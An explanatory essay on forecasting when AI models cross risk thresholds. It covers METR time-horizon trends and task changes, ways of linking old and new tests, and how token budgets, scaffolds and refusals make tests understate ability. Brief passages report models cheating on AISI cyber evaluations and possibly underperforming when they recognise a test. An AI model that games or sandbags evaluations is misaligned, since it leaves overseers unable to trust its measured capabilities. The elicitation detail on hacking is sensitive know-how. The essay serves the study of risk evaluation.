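In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had no formal threshold, Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of one hacking benchmark when given 30 attempts at each problem. Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress. Biology was easier to judge because Anthropic also ran trials with human experts. Experts who used Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a virus made an average of 6.6 critical errors, and Anthropic would have been concerned if the average had been below 1.8.

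For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff's judgment. It asked 16 employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolds and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. By its final count, none of the 16 thought the model had met the threshold or was likely to within three months.

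METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who saw no chance. The survey's title and wording presented it as a way to rule out the threshold. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied danger, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

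METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Only test results are available before release, and METR's tests were themselves close to saturation.

Anthropic called the situation a "gray zone" and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. That way, its compliance wouldn't depend on a subjective judgement of the model's ability.

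Staff opinion is also hard to turn into a trend. In February, the median employee in the survey estimated that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. In METR's November investigation, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express. Part of the difference is probably real, but the first survey deliberately included people who weren't heavy users, and the second figure came partly from informal Slack polls, so the two figures can't be read as a trend. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's overall acceleration on test scores instead.

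Nobody had a test that could settle whether Anthropic had crossed its later threshold, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read both the METR report and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had crossed it.

METR has begun to add tasks that people have to grade, because models are further from maxing them out. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. But if every model scores zero on a test, a forecaster can't tell from the scores whether the first success will come with the next model or ten models later.

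## Can a trend be continued when the test is replaced?

Forecasters can usually continue a trend when the test is replaced, but the switch adds error, which tends to affect the estimated pace more than the starting level. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the horizon of the strongest model it re-measured rose by only 11%, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

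Replacing a test breaks a trend because scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. If one model gets 90% on an old test and its successor gets 30% on a harder new one, those scores alone don't show whether the successor is better, or by how much. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* attributes the lack of any long-term trend line in AI before time horizons to this problem. Putting old and new scores on one scale is called linking, and it requires something that the two tests share, such as a unit, some models or some tasks.

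### Sharing a unit

METR originally measured tasks by how long they take people. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three. One had 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Because every task was measured in human time, METR could fit one curve through all of them.

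In principle, a trend measured in human working time can continue on a new test because the unit stays the same, but the comparison is only as reliable as the estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with more realistic assumptions about those times. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task, and counting the failed attempts too raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

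An error that stretches every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without tilting it. But it matters when the trend is continued on a new test whose times are stretched by a different factor. Suppose the people who time the new test are slower than those who timed the old one, and the new times are 2.3 times too long. Every model's result on the new test is then 1.2 doublings too high, which looks like almost five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data.

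### Running the same models on both tests

Testers can check the join by running some models, called anchor models, on both tests. Suppose three anchor models produce the following time horizons.

| Anchor model | Old test | New test | Ratio | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1.2 hours | 1.2 | +0.26 |
| B | 2 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| C | 4 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.3 | +0.38 |

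The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. It averages 0.16 doublings, a ratio of about 1.12, so dividing a result on the new test by 1.12 puts it on the old scale. A 16-hour horizon on the new test becomes 14.3 hours.

The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.28 doublings. Dividing by the square root of three gives the standard error of their average, about 0.16 doublings, or 0.64 months at a four-month doubling time. The adjustment is no bigger than its standard error, so these anchors don't show that the tests differ. Because three numbers give a poor estimate of their own spread, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors (nearly three months) each way, instead of the usual two.

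Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of replacements. A standard error of 0.64 months per replacement becomes 1.3 months after four replacements and 1.9 after nine. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 2.6 months after four and 5.8 after nine.

An error in the link between the tests shifts the forecast more through the pace than through the starting level. Suppose the best model had a 4-hour horizon on the old test, and eight months later a better model has a 16-hour horizon on the new one. After conversion, that is 1.84 doublings in eight months, or one every 4.4 months, which puts a threshold of 160 hours on the old scale about 15 months away. If the link is wrong by one standard error, the threshold is 13 or 17 months away. The same error would move the date by only 20 days if it affected just the starting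 level. A longer trend with more models on each side of the join would reduce this effect.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. It added 73 from the same collection of software tasks, including some it had left out earlier because they hadn't yet passed its quality checks. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

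METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some were far behind the leading models when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. These are the old and new horizons, in minutes, for seven of the 14.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
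| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two GPT-4 models lost about half their horizon on average between versions, while the five newer models gained about 23%, which makes the trend steeper. The average ratio across all seven models is 0.96, so anyone who linked the versions with that single ratio, as in the hypothetical case above, would miss the change in slope and wrongly conclude that the two sets of tasks are interchangeable.

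How much this matters depends on where the trend starts. The forecasts below use the formula from the first section, start from Opus 4.5's horizon on each version, and keep the threshold at 160 hours.

| Trend fitted since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast, old tasks | Forecast, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 33 months | 32 months |
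| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 27 months | 21 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 18 months | 14 months |

For a trend since 2023, changing the tasks brought the forecast forward by six months. Less than one of those months comes from Opus 4.5's higher horizon, and the rest comes from the trend's faster pace.

The stability in the first row is partly a result of METR's method. METR had no new measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both trends. Because these models are at the start of the trend, they strongly affect its slope. If the new tasks had lowered GPT-3's horizon as they lowered GPT-4's, the long-run doubling time would have shortened too.

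METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers natural when tasks are added without rigid selection criteria. The new doubling time of 131 days falls just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one.

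METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. It found that the software explained little of the change, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes without a significant difference in its scores, so the estimate can move by a third mostly through noise. This is a reason to distrust any link that depends on two or three anchors.

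*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, treated the faster trend as the main news in the update and estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Most of that speed-up was already visible on the old tasks, where horizons doubled every 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold a year. The old tasks give 1.9 doublings a year since 2019 and 3.4 since 2024. The new tasks raise the second figure to 4.1, so about a third of the apparent acceleration appeared only with the new tasks.

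Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides independent evidence that the acceleration is real. It finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). Epoch AI cautions that fields without these advantages may not have sped up as much, which matters for forecasts of biological risk.

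### Keeping some of the same tasks

Anchor models have to be run again, but shared tasks don't require new runs, because an old model's recorded results can be reused for any task that stays in the test. METR left 102 tasks unaltered and changed only the human time on another 13, so in principle an old model's results on 115 tasks can be reused, provided that the new software has little effect on the results.

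Shared tasks are older, so the best models may already score near the maximum on them. They can also get easier over time as solutions appear online or developers train on similar problems. A new model then looks more capable than it is, and the forecast date comes out too early.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses shared models and shared tasks together. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$, and estimates all of them at once from the record of passes and failures. A common version is

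$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $a$ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR sets a task's difficulty from its human time and doesn't estimate it from the models' results.

The method joins two tests through a model that has taken both. Suppose model A takes only the old test and passes 50% of it, model C takes only the new test and passes 50%, and model B passes 80% of the old test and 20% of the new. Suppose also that all tasks within a test are equally difficult and equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. On the old test, B's odds of success are 4 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B's odds are four times A's. On the new test, C's odds are four times B's. C's odds are therefore 16 times A's on any task, although A and C never took the same test. The method predicts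 that C would pass 94% of the old test and A about 6% of the new one.

All of this depends on model B and the assumption that both tests measure the same ability. If B is unusually bad at the new kind of task, C will look much stronger than it is.

Fithian combined this method with a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time, and the resulting horizons predicted held-out results better. The steady rise in difficulty beyond 30 minutes is encouraging for a test extended from hours to days, although it may not continue past the longest tasks in the data. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a test adds longer tasks.

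Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, includes an appendix that joins the old and new versions of METR's test to use all of METR's models. It finds that four shapes of growth fit the data equally well, so even a perfect link between the versions would not show which shape to use. With a constant doubling time, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. With one kind of accelerating growth, the range is July 2028 to March 2032.

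The same reanalysis argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Whether or not that is right, a change of statistical method can break a series just as a change of tasks can. If someone plotted METR's 80% horizons for older models and the reanalysis's for newer ones, the change of method alone would lower the line by more than three doublings where the two sets of estimates meet.

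### Combining many tests into an index

A composite index applies item response theory to whole tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each test a difficulty and a slope, and each model a single score. Models that have taken several tests put those tests on a common scale. When models reach the top score on one test, the other tests continue the series.

Forecasters also use the index to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure. According to Naam, about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among METR's models. At that rate, if the last reliable measurement is 3 hours, a model 10 points higher should have a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate would be 17 hours if the true rate is four points per doubling, and 9.5 hours if it is six. For a model 20 points higher, the estimates are 96 hours at four points per doubling, 48 at five and 30 at six.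 The converted horizon therefore becomes less reliable the further a model is beyond the last measured one.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made such an extrapolation from Anthropic's version of the index. He estimated that the most powerful models available can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Naam disputes that such numbers describe real research work, but his objection is to the tests themselves, so a better link wouldn't settle it.

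METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic also depends on Anthropic's index, as The Indian Express reports. If newer tests in the index gave more points for the same gain in ability, the index would accelerate even if progress did not. When METR changed its own tasks, the measured pace since 2023 rose by about 26%. The low end of the confidence interval for Anthropic is a 50% rise, so an effect of that size probably wouldn't explain all of the acceleration. The comparison is rough because the two measures work differently.

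### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 went further than Time Horizon 1.1, adding tasks that Newsroom America describes as more open-ended than the originals and, by METR's estimates, far longer. Those estimates matter because human time links the old tasks to the new ones. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had recorded human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. If the estimates for new long tasks were on average 50% too high, horizons in that range would be about 50% too long. At a four-month doubling time, that error would add 2.3 months of apparent progress.

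Open-ended tasks raise a different problem. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but nobody can convert those ratings to hours or calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who cares about such work has to start a new data series.

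### What no link can repair

Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it on tests created later, so it can't become an anchor for them. METR could use an early GPT-4 version and OpenAI's o1-preview as anchors only because it ran them on the new tasks shortly before the models were withdrawn.

An anchor model also has to score within the range that each test can measure. Mythos Preview would make a poor anchor between AISI's hacking tasks and a harder replacement because it maxed out the old tasks, and a much weaker model would be no better because it would fail everything on the replacement. Suppose the old test works for horizons up to 16 hours and the new one works from 4 hours. Only models between those levels can link the two, and if horizons double every four months, the leading models pass through that range in eight months. Testers who wait until the old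 test has completely stopped working may find that the best anchors are no longer available.

The choice of new tasks can also bias the trend. Testers want tasks that current models fail, since those leave room for progress. Suppose two equally able models each pass half of 100 candidate tasks. If testers keep only the 50 tasks that the first model failed, it scores 0% on the new test, while the second scores about 50% if its successes are unrelated to the first's. If the second model came out later, this gap looks like progress. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, which shrinks the gap, but the error still favours the later model and makes forecasts too early. Running the first model again corrects for failures that were bad luck, but not for those that reflect its particular weaknesses. Testers can avoid the bias by choosing tasks without looking at which models pass them, though this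 is harder when they need tasks beyond the best model's reach.

Finally, the new test may measure a different ability. Opus 4.5, released within a few months of GPT-5, had a horizon 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on METR's old tasks but 1.5 times as long on the new ones, although most of the tasks were the same. In biology the change could be far greater. Suppose testers replaced the virology questions, on which o3 matched top experts, with a test of how much AI helps novices in a lab. The trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit, so a forecaster who joined the two results into one series would see ability collapse within months. Running anchor models on both tests would produce a conversion ratio, but it would be meaningless because answering questions and helping someone in a lab are different abilities.

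## How much ability do tests miss because of how the model is run?

A test with enough hard tasks can still miss much of what a model can do. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent leading model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes when testers let it read and write at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. When they raised the limit to 50 million, the horizon was about four hours. That sixfold increase equals about a year of progress at the doubling time AISI had estimated. But on a test of medical advice, a token limit hundreds of times higher than usual made almost no difference.

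The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation. It makes models look further from a threshold than they are, so it tends to make forecast dates too late.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability and have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or misread the instructions. A score therefore shows the least a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful behaviour. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate it.

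The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and underperform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons managing AI risk is unusually hard. The score would still be a lower bound, but testers couldn't tell how far it fell below the model's real ability, and a bigger budget might not help.

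*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about one testing setup unless the researchers say how they ran the model. When forecasters draw a trend through scores from academic papers that omit this, the trend partly reflects changes in the setups.

### Prompts, tools, scaffolds and extra training

Improvements from better prompts and better tools are hard to compare because researchers usually report them on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a better prompt raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

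| Improvement | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | Many tests | over 9 | 10 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | 0.1% of training compute |
| Scaffold that lets the model try, check and revise | Programming | over 10 | 80 times the running cost |
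| Fine-tuned checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% of training compute, 200 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% of training compute |

On the programming test, GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, although OpenAI had probably used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4. Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training run, so people who cannot afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

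A forecaster can convert these gains into months of scaling. If developers raise training compute fourfold a year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months, and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months.

The estimates of individual gains are rough, though. Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, and researchers tend to choose tests that suit their own technique. The measure is also unreliable when extra training barely helps on a test, because almost any improvement then looks enormous. One of Davidson and colleagues' estimates was 1.2 million, and they admit that some of their numbers look implausible. They also expect diminishing returns from combining techniques, so the gains shouldn't be multiplied together.

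Testers now use several of these techniques routinely, so the 2023 numbers don't measure today's gap. But scaffolds still matter. Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup that Opus 4.6 achieved on a piece of code. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer to leave room for improvements that nobody has made yet. Developers would apply protective measures at a lower measured ability than the one that worries them.

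Refusals can also hide ability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on 39 problems from hacking competitions, three times each, and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 65.8%. Of the 234 attempts by Sol and Terra, 88 succeeded, 145 ended in refusal and only one failed for any other reason. Some of the problems they refused may have been harder than the ones they attempted, but Sol is surely better at hacking than its score suggests. Someone who found a way around the refusals could use that ability.

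### Letting the model try again

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, but testers who run it once will usually record a failure.

Whether 30 attempts is a fair test depends on whether the user can recognise success. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, but a novice with 30 different sets of instructions for growing a virus may have no way to pick the right one without testing them in a lab.

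AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, extra submissions added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. People using a model to answer a question for the first time don't have that feedback, so the larger gain overstates what most users could achieve.

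The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but raised it by only 3 to 6 points on the programming and mathematics tests. Newer models tended to benefit less from separate runs on all five benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one on two of the benchmarks.

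### Larger token budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that, in experiments with the security firm Irregular, recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical hacking evaluations allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, larger budgets had rarely changed results much, because models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck after a mistake.

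McFadyen and colleagues checked whether this was also true outside hacking. They gave models far more tokens than usual and had the software replace older parts of a long run with a summary so the model could keep working. The gains below are averages across the six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
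| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Gains on the two programming tests were small because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these tests by about 25%.

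On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the token budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. If that is right, larger budgets may add little to tests that ask for written answers about biology, but McFadyen and colleagues didn't include such a test.

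Hacking scores had the most room to rise with larger token budgets. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also tested five models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and three of the five were still improving at 100 million.

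A fixed token budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. In data from 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A budget that is ample for short tasks can therefore cut a model off on the long ones that matter most for a time horizon. Task length predicts token use only loosely, though, since Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

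*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to perform equally well. At that rate, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million improves performance about as much as using 8.5 times as much training compute. The rate varies between tasks, and it can't apply once a model has stopped improving with more tokens.

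### What a constant gap and a growing gap do to a forecast

AISI's hacking horizons show how much the gap can matter. A rise from 40 minutes to four hours is a factor of six, or $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is about 12 months of progress. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, which is 2.8 doublings or about 13 months.

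The 14-hour figure is shaky because it is longer than any task in AISI's test. AISI obtained it with a penalised curve fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model passes nearly every task, so the figure depends partly on the penalty.

A constant gap, like any other error in the starting level, leaves the fitted doubling time correct but makes the forecast date too late by a fixed amount, $D \times \log_2 g$, where $D$ is the doubling time and $g$ is the gap as a ratio. A sixfold gap and a 4.7-month doubling time give the 12 months above.

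A growing gap between measured and actual ability also makes the fitted trend too slow. This seems to be happening in hacking, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more consistently, and a small token budget can hide both. Among models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, that means a doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

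These doubling times are much shorter than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated over a longer period and before Mythos Preview. At 67 to 91 days per doubling, models cross a sixfold gap in about 6 to 8 months rather than 12.

The table below uses the midpoints of both ranges and keeps the 160-hour threshold from the earlier examples.

| Forecast based on | Starting level | Doubling time | Months until crossing |
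|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 79 days | about 16 |
| Corrected starting level, uncorrected pace | 14 hours | 79 days | about 9 |
| Scores at 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 45 days | about 5 |

Correcting only the starting level, as if the gap were constant, moves the forecast about seven months earlier. Correcting the pace as well moves it another four months earlier. With these doubling times, the gap doubles about every three and a half months, so a correction factor measured last year would already be too small.

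These dates illustrate the size of the error and aren't predictions. If token needs grow in line with human time, or somewhat more slowly, as AISI's data suggest, scaling up from "The Last Ones" implies that a 160-hour task would need roughly 130 to 240 million tokens. Unless models become more efficient, the trend at 50 million tokens would flatten before it reached the threshold, and a forecaster would need an even larger budget.

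The gap between measured and true ability can also shrink, which makes forecasts too early. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 2 hours to 8 in a year, a doubling every six months. If testers measured only half an hour on the old model because of a poor scaffold, but the full 8 hours on the new one, progress looks like a doubling every three months. To avoid this, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing old and new models with the same setup over the same wide range of budgets.

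AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold partly so that its results are comparable over time. A fixed setup prevents improvements in testing from looking like progress in AI, but it doesn't keep the gap between measured and actual ability constant. If newer models make better use of tokens beyond the cap than older models do, the measured trend will be slower than the real one.

### Could testers outspend any real attacker?

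Testers might also overstate the danger by spending more on a model than any attacker would. Kassianik and colleagues prefer to measure what a model can do at a given cost, although they accept that high-budget tests track abilities attackers can use. They are mainly concerned with security teams, who pay for every search and every step of an investigation.

For hacking, cost looks like a weak objection. In the same experiments, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the problems when capped at $0.80 per attempt and 86% when capped at $2.10. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a $60 run used all 50 million tokens, the price was $1.20 per million. Even at that rate, a billion tokens would cost $1,200, which many criminals could afford.

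The objection is stronger when an attack must succeed often or against many targets. If a run costs $60 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $1,200 on average, and 1,000 successes cost $1.2 million. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore includes financial capacity among the traits it uses to classify attackers. It also argues that earlier evaluations with small token budgets underestimated what attackers could do with AI.

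Testers can give a model software that reports whether its answers are correct, or spend weeks building a scaffold for one type of task. A score that depends on such help may overstate what a novice attacker could do with the model, even if the attacker could afford the tokens.

For AI research, the objection mostly fails, because the people who would use the model to speed up research are its developers, who have the compute, the engineers and the incentive to get the most out of it.

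The best test budget depends on whose ability the threshold describes. A curve of scores against budget is more useful than one score, since the low end shows what a casual user might do and the high end shows what a well-funded group might do. A forecaster with only one score has to guess the rest of the curve, and attackers' budgets may grow before the forecast date.

### Raising the budget until scores stop rising

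AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets". Testers would keep raising the budget until a larger one no longer helps the model solve harder tasks, and only then treat a low score as evidence of low ability.

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a model was still improving by comparing its score at the largest token budget with its score at half that budget. They converted the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens and treated anything below 1 point as a plateau. A model that scores 70% at 25 million tokens and 71% at 50 million gains $1/\log_{10}2 \approx 3.3$ points per tenfold increase, so it would count as still improving.

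The main obstacle is cost. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. If a doubling adds 4 points and a model scores 70% at 50 million tokens, reaching 90% would take five more doublings, or 1.6 billion tokens per attempt. Testers also have to repeat attempts over many tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, but the savings on long hacking tasks may differ. The software also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success can matter more than the average.

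A model's performance can plateau before the model reaches its limit. In the AISI study, models may have stopped improving because the scaffold didn't suit the task. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems where every attempted solution is scored. The agents kept improving, but more and more slowly, until starting a new run would have been a better use of tokens. On one packing puzzle, the researchers split 100 million tokens across three runs, an approach that would be expected to beat one long run about 82% of the time and ten short runs about 89% of the time. Testers who only lengthened a single run could have mistaken its slowdown for the model's limit.

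MIRI found a plateau in every period of model releases it examined, which suggests that testers can sometimes reach one. But newer models often keep improving at budgets where older ones stopped, so testers have to look for the plateau again with each generation. AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. This would help most with hard tasks, but lower-budget runs may show no successes on them. Larger budgets also bring the strongest models to the test's ceiling sooner, so testers need longer tasks as well as more tokens.

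## What do new training methods do to a fitted trend?

A trend fitted to past models reflects their training methods. When developers find a better method, new models can rise above the trend line, and forecasts that extend the line then predict capability thresholds too late. Forecasts can also predict them too early, by extending a burst of progress that won't last. The main recent example of a new method is reasoning training, which reached the public in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. It upset both trends fitted to earlier models' scores and predictions based on training compute.

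### How reasoning training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, which they call pre-training. All later training is post-training. In one form of post-training, called reasoning training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds of this process, called reinforcement learning, models get better at breaking up problems, checking steps and dropping approaches that fail.

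Models can complete much longer tasks when they can write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes when it has to answer without written reasoning, and that such horizons had doubled only about once a year since 2019. METR gave the older GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes when it could reason at length and use tools. The two sets of tasks differ, so the roughly seventyfold gap is only a loose guide to how much written reasoning helps.

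### Why training compute stopped predicting ability

Before reasoning training was introduced, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last, so planned spending on compute was a fair guide to future ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pre-training compute to continue that pattern. But OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

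According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training until 2024. With reasoning training, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed.

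On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150. Models without reasoning training had been gaining about 6 points a year. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a score of 150 in mid-2027, nearly two years after GPT-5 reached it.

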